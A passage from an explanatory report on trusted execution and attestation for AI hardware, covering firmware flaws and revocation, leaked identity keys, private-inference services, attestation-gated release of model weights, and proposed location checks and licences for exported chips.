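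TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to each verification. The paper cites 300 milliseconds for DCEA to get a signed statement from a virtual security chip and 550 milliseconds from a physical one. These delays hardly matter for a model that loads once and runs for days. DCEA's extra steps also provide some evidence about the hypervisor, which the other methods do not check.

### Proof of Cloud

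*Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach) uses the term "Proof of Cloud" for cryptographic proof that a confidential workload is running on hardware in a known provider's infrastructure, and counts POE and DCEA as examples. The proof makes explicit that the tenant is trusting the guards and staff of a named company.

The proof describes the provider's inventory at one moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest or compromised operator could remove an approved server from the building, and the server would keep passing until its endorsement expired or the provider updated its records. Ownership by a known company also does not establish which country a chip is in, which government location checks would have to show.

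According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Microsoft's Azure signed evidence in the first half of 2026 that a CVM was running in its cloud. Google did not do this for ordinary CVMs, so someone could run Google's published firmware in a private laboratory and produce a TDX report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. The hosting companies OVH and OpenMetal also offered no signed statement of ownership.

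An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, was using human witnesses to confirm where specific machines were. Its planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring were not yet running. Witnesses can vouch for a machine when the owner cannot or will not sign anything, but visiting every CPU is impractical in a large cloud.

The same article reported that Intel had published the POE design but not the tools for it. By September 2026, *TEE Anchor* described POE as part of Intel's attestation software, so owners of Intel servers may now be able to issue these endorsements without building a separate system.

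All four methods identify the CPU, not the GPU. They still help with the GPU, because an approved CPU in a guarded building is less likely to have had its key stolen, and a tenant can then rely on the CPU's report to identify the attached GPU. A provider could also sign a list of its GPUs, since each one has a unique certificate. The tenant could then detect a GPU report borrowed from outside the fleet, even if the CPU report were forged, but not one borrowed from another machine in the same data centre.

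## Keeping attestation valid through updates, revocation and repair

Even a machine in a guarded, approved data centre can become unsafe when someone discovers a flaw in the firmware it already runs. Its attestation report is still accurate, but verifiers now need to reject the firmware version it lists. Such flaws are found often, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November 2026. These covered over 200 vulnerabilities, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and some had no fix yet.

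### Who has to act after a flaw is found

| Step | Who acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the firmware and raise its security version | Chip maker | Signed firmware that a verifier can tell apart from the old one |
| Add the fix to a BIOS package, if necessary | Server maker | An update for a particular server |
| Install the update | Cloud operator | The machine reports the new version |
| Certify the key that belongs to the new version | Chip maker | A valid certificate chain for the updated machine |
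| Publish new reference values | Chip maker | A list that marks the old version as out of date |
| Fetch and enforce the new values | Tenant or verification service | Machines without the fix fail |

Certification is a separate step because Intel and AMD processors derive the key behind their reports partly from firmware versions. An update can therefore give a machine a new key, which needs its own certificate.

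How an operator fixes a flaw depends on where it is. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, an operator can replace the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that manages CVMs, without a restart if the hypervisor supports this. Other fixes need a new BIOS and a reset, which interrupts customers and gives the operator a reason to delay them.

### Intel's recovery of February 2026

Intel calls this process TCB recovery and numbers each round. Round 21 concerned the TDX module. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi et al., 2026) describes five vulnerabilities that Google found while reviewing the module with Intel in mid-2025. One let a hostile hypervisor take over a CVM completely, and the other four leaked the module's confidential memory.

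Suppose an operator runs a server with a fourth-generation Xeon processor. It installed all of Intel's updates from August 2025, including TDX module 1.5.16, but nothing since. The result of attestation depends on whether the verifier asks Intel for "early" or "standard" reference values:

| Date | Event | Result with "early" values | Result with "standard" values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2026 | Intel has not yet disclosed the flaws | Up to date | Up to date |
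| 10 February 2026 | Intel discloses the flaws; module 1.5.24 fixes them on this processor | Out of date | Up to date |
| 11 August 2026 | Intel discloses more flaws, in modules up to 1.5.28 or 2.0.16 | Out of date | Up to date |
| 10 February 2027 | The "standard" values catch up with round 21 | Out of date | Out of date |

Intel makes "standard" the default, so a verifier that keeps it would still accept the server in December 2026, ten months after the flaws became public. Fortanix reports that Intel's delay grew from six weeks to six months and then to twelve.

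Intel justifies grace periods by arguing that an immediate "out of date" status could cut off a large share of a service's users. This makes sense when users cannot update their machines themselves, but it makes little sense for a tenant who fears the operator. A tenant with valuable weights should therefore request the early values.

Stricter reference values take effect only when someone checks a machine against them. A CVM that already has its decryption key keeps it until the tenant stops the CVM, so the tenant needs to attest running machines again after each vulnerability disclosure. If the flaw let the host read memory, an update cannot show whether the host had already copied the weights.

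Version numbers do not always show whether a machine has a fix. After fixing a physical-access flaw that it considered out of scope, AMD told customers to check a bit in the attestation report's platform information rather than require a higher minimum version. A policy that compared only version numbers could accept a machine without this fix.

GPU attestation policies need a separate minimum video BIOS version for each model. NVIDIA's minimum for confidential mode on the H800, an export version of the H100, is 96.00.5E, well below the H100's minimum. A tenant who applied the H100's minimum to every Hopper GPU could reject a supported H800.

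### Flaws in the silicon

Firmware can sometimes work around a hardware flaw without removing it. Google researchers found that ROM code in AMD processors did not properly check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker with administrator access could load malicious microcode and break the protection of a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

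AMD cannot rewrite the ROM in chips it has already sold, so it released new microcode that stops an attacker from loading malicious microcode afterwards. For some processors, it also released new SEV firmware so that the attestation report shows the protection. AMD says tenants should look for SEV-SNP version 0x18 on third-generation EPYC processors and 0x17 on fourth-generation ones.

AMD sent these fixes to server makers on 13 and 16 December 2024 and published the flaw on 3 February 2025. It did not list Zen 5 as affected until 7 April. The server maker MiTAC Computing dated its notice 10 June, four months after AMD's. Some servers may have received the update sooner, but a fix can exist for months before every operator can install it.

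Skyfall, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data that a processor leaves in its cache. According to The Hacker News, a hypervisor can deliberately make a confidential virtual machine (CVM) fail to start, then use an earlier timing flaw to read part of the CVM's saved state. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD's microcode fix is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to send server makers the platform firmware only in November, the month the attack became public.

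Other hardware flaws, such as the missing freshness protection that DDRop exploits, cannot be fixed in firmware. The tenant must rely on the site's physical security or wait for a new processor.

### When an identity key leaks

A firmware update does not stop someone who has stolen a device's identity key from forging attestation reports. The thief can sign a report containing any version numbers and measurements, and the newest reference values are usually public. After TEE.fail, for example, someone with a stolen Intel key could have claimed to run TDX module 1.5.24 on the day Intel released it, without running TDX at all.

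Tying keys to firmware versions does not help if an attacker has the underlying secret, or still has the machine and can extract the keys again after each update.

The manufacturer therefore has to revoke the device's certificate, and verifiers have to fetch the new revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers disclosed their attack on 28 October 2025 and ran a bot that signed fake reports with a genuine key. Intel revoked the key and told verifiers to use a list downloaded after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, 12 days after the disclosure. Intel warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would keep accepting the fake reports because it used a saved copy of the old list.

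This case was easy because the researchers had advertised the stolen key. Intel asks people to report suspected misuse of keys, but a thief who forged only a few reports might never attract attention. A tenant's verifier cannot distinguish a careful forgery from a genuine report.

Revocation also disables attestation on the genuine machine, so its owner then needs a new identity for it. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod asked how to replace a leaked key and how long this takes, but the thread shows no reply. Elod worried that a previous owner of a second-hand processor could extract a key and use it years later.

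Auditing a machine and locking it away protects a key created afterwards, but not one that somebody has already copied. If a key has leaked, the owner of a Caliptra chip with a free slot could create a new identity, but the owner of an H100 would have to replace the GPU.

### Revoking a device or a whole model

Revoking a whole model, unlike revoking one machine's certificate, affects every customer who owns it. A manufacturer should therefore do it only when all units have the same fault, such as a shared secret that lets an attacker recover any chip's identity key. NVIDIA could revoke a GPU model's certificate, which would make every GPU that depends on it fail attestation.

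Intel also withdraws old processor models in stages, even if nobody has broken them. First it ends free security updates, although it may sell extended support. Later it stops looking for vulnerabilities in the product, so it no longer has evidence that the processor is secure. From the next TCB recovery, Intel stops giving that processor a positive attestation result, at least to verifiers that use the early values.

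### Repair, return and resale

Hardware faults create similar problems, because a repair can change a device's measurements, its identity, or both:

| Event | Evidence that should change | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer opens a debug port | The report shows debugging enabled; Caliptra also uses different keys | Withhold secrets until the device restarts with the port closed |
| Operator replaces one GPU in a rack | A new device certificate appears | Remove the old GPU from the approved list, attest the new one, and agree on new session keys |
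| Owner returns a GPU to the manufacturer | The owner's approved list no longer includes it | Remove it before it leaves the building |
| Manufacturer repairs the GPU's memory by burning fuses | The identity stays the same, but some measurements may change | Accept only values on the manufacturer's updated list |
| Owner sells the GPU | The new owner's certificate or inventory entry replaces the old one | Erase stored secrets and register the GPU again |

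After an engineer closes a debug port, the next attestation report may look the same as before the repair. This is reasonable if the hardware cleared its secrets when the port opened, as Caliptra does. But the report does not show who had the device or for how long, so the owner also needs a service record. Remeasuring the external firmware would reveal many changes, but not hardware that somebody had added to the server's memory bus.

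Some designs use a one-way state for returned parts. In OpenTitan, the open-source root of trust behind the Darjeeling chiplet design, a chip that enters the return state gives engineers test access but cannot go back to production. This protects the next owner from receiving a chip with test access still enabled. However, the manufacturer must scrap a chip it might otherwise have repaired, which is expensive for a large accelerator. NVIDIA says it introduced memory-channel repair on some Hopper GPUs partly to avoid unnecessary returns.

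Replacing one GPU in a rack also changes the protected group. If the tenant's key server uses the hash R to identify the attached GPU, the CVM must compute a new R from the replacement's certificate. The operator should be able to match that certificate to a repair order. If the operator can't, the tenant should treat the change as a possible substitution.

Before sending a device away for repair or resale, its owner should end every confidential session, reset the device so that it wipes its memory, and erase any secrets in external flash or on the server's disks. A broken GPU may be unable to run the wipe. Removing power erases the data in its memory, but not the identity key in its fuses. A repair firm, courier or later owner could have the chip long enough to attack that key in a laboratory.

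### How much depends on the manufacturer

NVIDIA signs the firmware, certifies the identity keys and runs the services that verifiers rely on. If NVIDIA approved malicious firmware, these services could lead a tenant to trust it even while working correctly.

Ordinary mistakes are better documented than malicious acts. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice on Intel's forum, Scott_R_Intel admitted that Intel's early reference values had been too strict since mid-May 2025. Some machines needed a new BIOS to get the best result, although a microcode update from the operating system should have been enough. Intel planned to correct this in August. The problem affected only verifiers that used the early values, so stricter checking reduces reliability.

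Intel's verification library had the opposite fault and could omit security advisories that applied to a machine's TDX software. The overall status was still correct, but a policy that checked for a particular advisory might have missed it. Intel fixed this in version 1.24 of its attestation software in late 2025. It then found another flaw in versions 1.20 to 1.24, rated 8.9 out of 10 for severity, and fixed it in version 1.25. Tenants therefore have to update their verifier as well as the machines it checks.

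A tenant that runs its own verifier depends less on the manufacturer, but it still has no independent assessment of the firmware unless someone outside the manufacturer examines it.

### What independent reviews have found

Google's TDX review shows that access to source code helps reviewers. Intel supplied the code and documentation, and the reviewers had a TDX machine to test possible attacks on. Swidowski and colleagues report that features introduced since TDX 1.0 had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. Much of the review concerned live migration, which moves a running CVM between machines.

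Google had already reviewed TDX 1.0, and Microsoft had reviewed version 1.5 with Intel. Both reviews found vulnerabilities, but the third review found another in production software that allowed a complete takeover of a CVM. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the new flaws against its confidential computing customers. In August 2026, Intel disclosed further TDX flaws that its employees had found. A clean review is therefore useful evidence about the version reviewed, but it should not count for much after the code changes.

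The reviewers could not examine MCHECK, the trusted code that checks the platform's configuration before TDX starts, because Intel did not make its source available. They describe it as undocumented and complex.

Caliptra's open design avoids this obstacle. Chip makers can share the same root of trust, so a reviewer's work can benefit several products. But each manufacturer connects Caliptra to its own fuses, debug circuits and firmware, which may be secret. A buyer also still has to trust the factory to make the published circuit.

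The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. review programme can help with closed firmware. An approved laboratory examines a vendor's code and publishes a signed summary that includes a hash of the reviewed firmware. A verifier could compare this hash with the device's measurement and accept only reviewed versions. The tenant would still depend on the laboratory's skill and on the review scope the vendor agreed to, but the vendor would no longer be the only party vouching for the code.

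### Moving to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a private elliptic-curve key from its public key. An attacker could then forge a manufacturer's firmware signatures or device certificates without opening a chip. Intel's current attestation uses elliptic-curve signatures, and the identity key in an NVIDIA Hopper GPU is also an elliptic-curve key.

Signatures that a future quantum computer could break are harder to replace in a chip than in ordinary software, because the chip's ROM contains the first signature check and its fuses may contain the identity key. An update could add a new signature to later firmware, but it could not make an old ROM check that signature. Accelerators that will still be in use when such a computer arrives therefore need quantum-resistant algorithms before they leave the factory.

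Caliptra's first generation could check firmware with an elliptic-curve signature as well as with LMS, a hash-based signature scheme. Each LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, which is acceptable for occasional firmware releases but impractical for a device that signs a report for every challenge. The second generation adds circuits for ML-DSA, a general-purpose post-quantum signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST approved in 2024. SPDM 1.4 added support for post-quantum algorithms in 2025.

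The new signatures are larger. At ML-DSA's highest security level, a public key and signature together occupy 7,219 bytes, compared with 192 for a 384-bit elliptic curve. For a chain of five certificates, such as NVIDIA's, that is about 36 kilobytes instead of 1, which is a lot for a security processor with little memory of its own, though not for a server.

During the transition to post-quantum signatures, a device can sign with both a classical and a post-quantum key. The verifier must require both signatures, so that a forger has to break both schemes. If it accepted either one alone, an attacker could remove the post-quantum signature and forge the classical one.

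The key exchange between the CVM and the GPU is in one respect more urgent to protect than signatures, because an operator could record it and the encrypted traffic today and decrypt the traffic later. A forged signature cannot change the result of a check that a tenant has already completed. Model weights may have lost most of their value by the time the traffic is decrypted, but medical records in a user's prompts may still be sensitive. Post-quantum signatures alone do not prevent this, so the two sides also need a post-quantum method of agreeing on session keys.

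## Matching the guarantees to AI uses

An H100's attestation report can be good evidence for a hospital that rents from a large cloud, and poor evidence for a government that suspects a smuggler has the chip. The report may be identical in both cases, but a different party holds the hardware. Four steps help to judge whether the protection suits a use:

1. **Name whoever holds the hardware.** This includes technicians who can open the server as well as the company that owns it.
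2. **Estimate what the holder gains by cheating.** Parts for an attack on server memory cost under $1,000, so price alone won't protect a valuable model. A large cloud company also risks its reputation, while an anonymous provider has little to lose.
3. **Choose the property that the use needs.** Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, which keeps data secret, from integrity, which ensures that the stated program really ran, and availability, which keeps a service running.
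4. **Find evidence that covers that holder and that property.** An attestation report works best against a holder who controls only the software. If the holder can open the machine, the report needs support from guards, inspections or a list of approved machines.

The third step can change the answer. A customer who suspects that a service has substituted a cheaper model needs integrity but may not care about secrecy. A hardware licence for export control would deliberately take away availability, which no TEE guarantees anyway.

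### Private inference

In private inference, a user sends personal data to a model in a data centre and does not want the company that provides the service to read it. That company often holds the hardware, writes the software and decides which versions to approve. It could profit from training on the data or selling what it learns. The user needs evidence about the software as well as confidentiality, because an approved program could save every prompt.

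Cryptography cannot yet replace trust in the hardware. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the audit Google commissioned from NCC Group, considers two cryptographic ways to compute on data without revealing it. These methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but AI inference takes millions to billions of times more computation.

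Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware trust: NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, Intel TDX on the CPUs, and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two protections beyond the usual arrangement. An append-only ledger lists all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, much like a cloud company's signed list of approved CPUs. For components that could leak user data, software attestation also depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief with one stolen Intel key would still lack the other vendor's evidence.

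Apple also treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, and promises to let outsiders inspect them. This should make an attack like TEE.fail harder, because TEE.fail needed control of the host's kernel.

Outside researchers are due to get every binary, a set of research tools, and access to live machines in a research mode. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so users still have to trust Apple. But researchers can search that software for code that saves prompts. Apple said at launch that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer, with a more detailed guide later in the year. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the platform meets Apple's goals, though both work for Google, which helped build it.

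Google's own service, Private AI Compute, gives users less direct evidence. Anderson and colleagues describe how a phone comes to trust a server:

1. The phone's software contains a fixed public key, which it uses to set up an encrypted connection.
2. Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the matching private key. It decrypts only for a server with a signed token.
3. Borg Prime, which manages jobs across Google's network, issues that token after checking the server's attestation report.

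The phone never checks the report itself. A rogue administrator would have to defeat several internal controls to exploit this, but Google as a whole could have Borg Prime approve an altered server without the phone detecting it. Anderson and colleagues consider Google's power to do this unavoidable and conclude that users are well protected from malicious insiders. They are right that the maker of the TPU could always build in a leak, but Google could make misuse easier to detect by letting outsiders see the attestation evidence.

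Google planned to do that in a later release. For the first release, in November 2025, it published hashes of the server programs, but hashes do not show what the programs do. Google described the external audit as a foundational step toward deeper independent checks.

Besides the timing leak in the network relay, the auditors found ways to exhaust a server's or user's resources, and a connection protocol that did not cryptographically check its full exchange of messages. They rated both risks as low, but could not determine whether anyone could exploit the protocol weakness. In response to the timing finding, Google said that traffic from many users makes it hard to single one out. The audit excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform beneath Google's CPU servers. That exclusion matters more now than in 2025 because the routing attacks of 2026 broke SEV-SNP.

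Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp. Its server sends attestation evidence to the client as they connect, which gives the client more to check than the phone receives in Google's system. NCC Group published a report on WhatsApp's message-summary service in 2025, but Meta has since revised its specification. Researchers who examined the revision in September 2026 still found the attested TLS flaw in it.

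Of the three, Apple's design gives outsiders the most to examine. Google's first release protects users better from Google's staff than from the company itself. Meta still has to fix the link between its attestation evidence and the user's connection.

### Releasing weights only to an attested machine

A company that runs its model on someone else's machines can keep the weights encrypted until a machine passes attestation, as in the opening example. This arrangement, called attestation-gated key release, defends against the cloud operator or a thief obtaining a copy of the model.

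*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, written by Manifold Labs and Intel, describes this process for a marketplace where anonymous providers rent out their own servers:

1. Manifold copies a standard virtual machine, encrypts its disk with a new random key, and calculates the measurement that the machine should produce at boot. The key server stores the disk key with that measurement.
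2. The provider downloads the encrypted machine and starts it. A small program that runs before the main operating system obtains a TDX report from the CPU.
3. The key server has Intel's Trust Authority verify the report, then compares the measurements with the stored value.
4. If they match, the key server sends the disk key in a form that only that CVM can open. If they differ, the disk stays encrypted.
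5. Once running, the CVM collects a report from its GPUs and includes it in a new CPU report. The key server checks both before the machine can receive any customer's work.
6. The CVM repeats the combined check about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time.

The disk opens in step 4, before the GPU check in step 5. A developer who uses this design for valuable weights should therefore encrypt them under a second key and release that key only after step 5.

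Manifold also ties each CVM to the provider's internet address to make it harder to move the CVM to another machine. This identifies the machine only weakly, because a provider who controls the network can send another machine's traffic through the same address. Honest providers also permanently lose access to the CVM if their address changes.

Repeated checks limit how long a failing machine can keep getting work, but they can't undo a theft. Over a 10-gigabit connection, an intruder could copy a 140-gigabyte model in about two minutes, long before the next check.

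Attestation also does not protect against flaws in the approved software. Suppose the program that serves the model has a bug that lets a specially written request read the program's memory. The measurement still matches, so the key server releases the key, as its policy requires, and the attacker can then read the weights through the bug.

Trusted execution and attestation do not prevent misuse by authorised users. A customer can collect a model's answers and use them to train a competing model without seeing the weights. An employee who can approve new measurements could approve a version of the software that sends the weights elsewhere, and attestation would then prove that this version was running as approved.

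The AI companies' documents describe further controls for this reason. Apple allows no privileged access to running machines, handles incoming network data in a separate process, and keeps attested keys in a CVM that receives no outside input. Google restricts where its servers can send data and requires more than one person to approve reading crash records. Both companies wrote these rules mainly to protect users' data, but they would also make weights harder to steal. A developer could also require two people to approve each new measurement.

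These protections are reasonable for valuable weights at a large cloud company, where guards restrict physical access to the servers. Manifold's anonymous providers can open their own servers, so a memory interposer is a realistic threat there, and repeating the CVM's attestation does not remove it.

### Measuring where a chip is

Export controls reverse the usual arrangement by making the accelerator's owner the party being checked. A government wants to know whether the owner has moved the chip to a forbidden country or lets a forbidden user run it. The owner may gain from lying and has unlimited time with the hardware. The government mainly needs integrity, meaning a true statement about the chip's location or use.

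A delay-based check limits how far away a chip can be, because signals cannot travel faster than light. TechSpot describes how a server could contact a chip over a secure channel and time the reply, which would be precise enough to identify the chip's country. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip.

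Suppose an owner says that a GPU is in Singapore. A server there sends a new nonce, the GPU signs it with its own key, and the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds. The GPU must then be within about 500 kilometres of the server, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but not China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over optical fibre, and about 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

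The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A computer in Singapore that forwarded the challenge to Shenzhen would have to wait for the real chip's signature. The location check no longer works if somebody extracts the chip's key and installs it in a computer near the server.

A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion also delays replies. If the chip needed 20 milliseconds to sign its reply, that would add 2,000 kilometres to the possible distance. If the owner keeps the chip offline, there is no reply to time, and the government would have to decide whether the chip was broken, switched off or smuggled.

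Even a perfect location check does not identify the chip's user. Someone in China could rent a GPU that never leaves Singapore.

### Licences and programmable limits

A chip that required a hardware licence would store a public key, and its firmware would not start without a signed licence for that particular chip. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a US congressman and former chip designer, was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting.

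A licence that expires needs a clock that the owner can't turn back, or the owner could reuse last year's licence forever. The chip can generate a new nonce at each start and accept only a licence that contains it, but then it can't start without a connection to the licence server. Alternatively, it can count its hours of operation in protected storage, which lets it work offline for a while. Both methods depend on firmware that the owner can't bypass, and owners of the CMP 170HX mining card have already removed restrictions that NVIDIA meant to be permanent.

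The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by adding a secure processor beside the accelerator to monitor its work and enforce rules. Both would sit inside an enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens it. The rules might limit how many chips can train a model together, or require the owner to report a large training run. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties to an agreement could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

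The secure processor would have to see all the relevant traffic. If the owner could route data around it, the chip might break the rules while reporting that it had kept them. Rival governments would also need to agree on who makes the secure processor, since neither would trust a part the other controlled. They could require several countries to approve each rule change. They could also require evidence from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does in Google's cloud.

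The mechanisms are at different stages:

| Mechanism | Status in December 2026 | How an uncooperative owner might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's location estimate | Deployed, but optional | Decline to install the software |
| Delay-based check for export control | Proposal, though NVIDIA's optional software also measures delay | Keep the chip offline or extract its key |
| Hardware licence for export control | Proposal | Bypass the firmware check |
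| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Proposal | Defeat the enclosure or the monitoring |

### NVIDIA's software and the American bill

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitors data-centre GPUs for faults, power use and performance. PC Guide, citing Reuters, says the service can estimate a GPU's location from the delay to NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would. The customer has to install it. NVIDIA now offers the service free and has published the source code of the part that runs on the customer's machine.

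The service also checks each GPU's attestation daily or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It monitors Hopper GPUs without checking their attestation. NVIDIA presents the service as a tool for managing equipment, and a smuggler would have no reason to install it.

Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking in December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the act might require mechanisms such as periodic location checks, and might also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

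Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the act a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose on-site audits instead of location signals. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive.

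The act then became part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that the last committee chairman needed to approve it had agreed to include it, along with two other chip bills. The bill's text, released on 8 December, included new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week, so the requirements were not yet law. A former White House official told them that the bill would also make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips, which would address the gap that a location check leaves.

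A separate bill to reward whistleblowers passed the Senate in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Informants could help with chips that never go online, which technical checks handle worst.

### The dispute over tracking and control

Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says in *The Chip Security Act* that without these checks, regulators must choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and looser ones, which allow smuggling. The group adds that they would let regulators focus their limited resources on smuggling.

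The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The physics of a delay-based check and the GPU's existing signing key support Foster's account, but a check that works when the owner cooperates may still fail against a smuggler.

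The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a required location feature would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. The size of this risk depends on the design. A feature that accepts outside commands would create a much larger attack surface than one that only signs a nonce, which needs little new code if the chip already supports attestation.

Some uses also reveal more about customers than others. A location check needs the chip's identity and the timing of its reply, but not the customer's prompts or weights. Whoever runs the server that does the check still learns where a company keeps its GPUs and when they are online. NVIDIA's monitoring software collects more, including how heavily customers use their GPUs. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. That is plausible if the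 law limits what the server collects and how long it keeps the records.

If NVIDIA also ran the location server, it would decide which customers appeared to be obeying the law. An independent server could measure the delays, though it would still depend on NVIDIA's certificates.

The most serious objection concerns remote disabling. NVIDIA says that its GPUs have no kill switches, and supporters of the Chip Security Act say that the act forbids them. The passage they quote provides only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This limits what the government could demand under the act, but it does not ban manufacturers from adding such a mechanism or stop Congress from requiring one later. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

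A licence system can act as a kill switch, because anyone who refuses renewals or takes the licence server offline for long enough can stop every chip that depends on it, including those in hospitals and allied countries. A location check carries much less of this risk because the chip keeps working when the check fails. Governments could use failed checks to decide where to send inspectors, and leave any penalty to a court.

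The table applies the four steps to each use:

| Use | Who holds the hardware, and the gain from cheating | Property needed | Evidence to require | Fit in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private inference | The service operator or its cloud; users' data | Confidentiality and software integrity | Attestation that the user's device checks, published software, audits | Good against rogue staff, weaker against the whole company |
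| Weights in a large cloud | The cloud company; a copy of the model | Confidentiality | Linked CPU and GPU reports, an approved-machine list, limits on staff access | Good if the developer trusts the site's security |
| Weights on a stranger's server | The stranger; a copy of the model | Confidentiality | Independent control of physical access | Poor for valuable weights |
| Location of exported chips | The owner; use or resale in a forbidden country | Integrity | Signed and timed replies, surprise inspections | Useful for finding suspicious cases, weak as proof |
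| Limits on how chips are used | The owner, perhaps a government; a commercial or military advantage | Integrity despite physical attack | Tamper-resistant hardware that all parties can inspect | Unproven |
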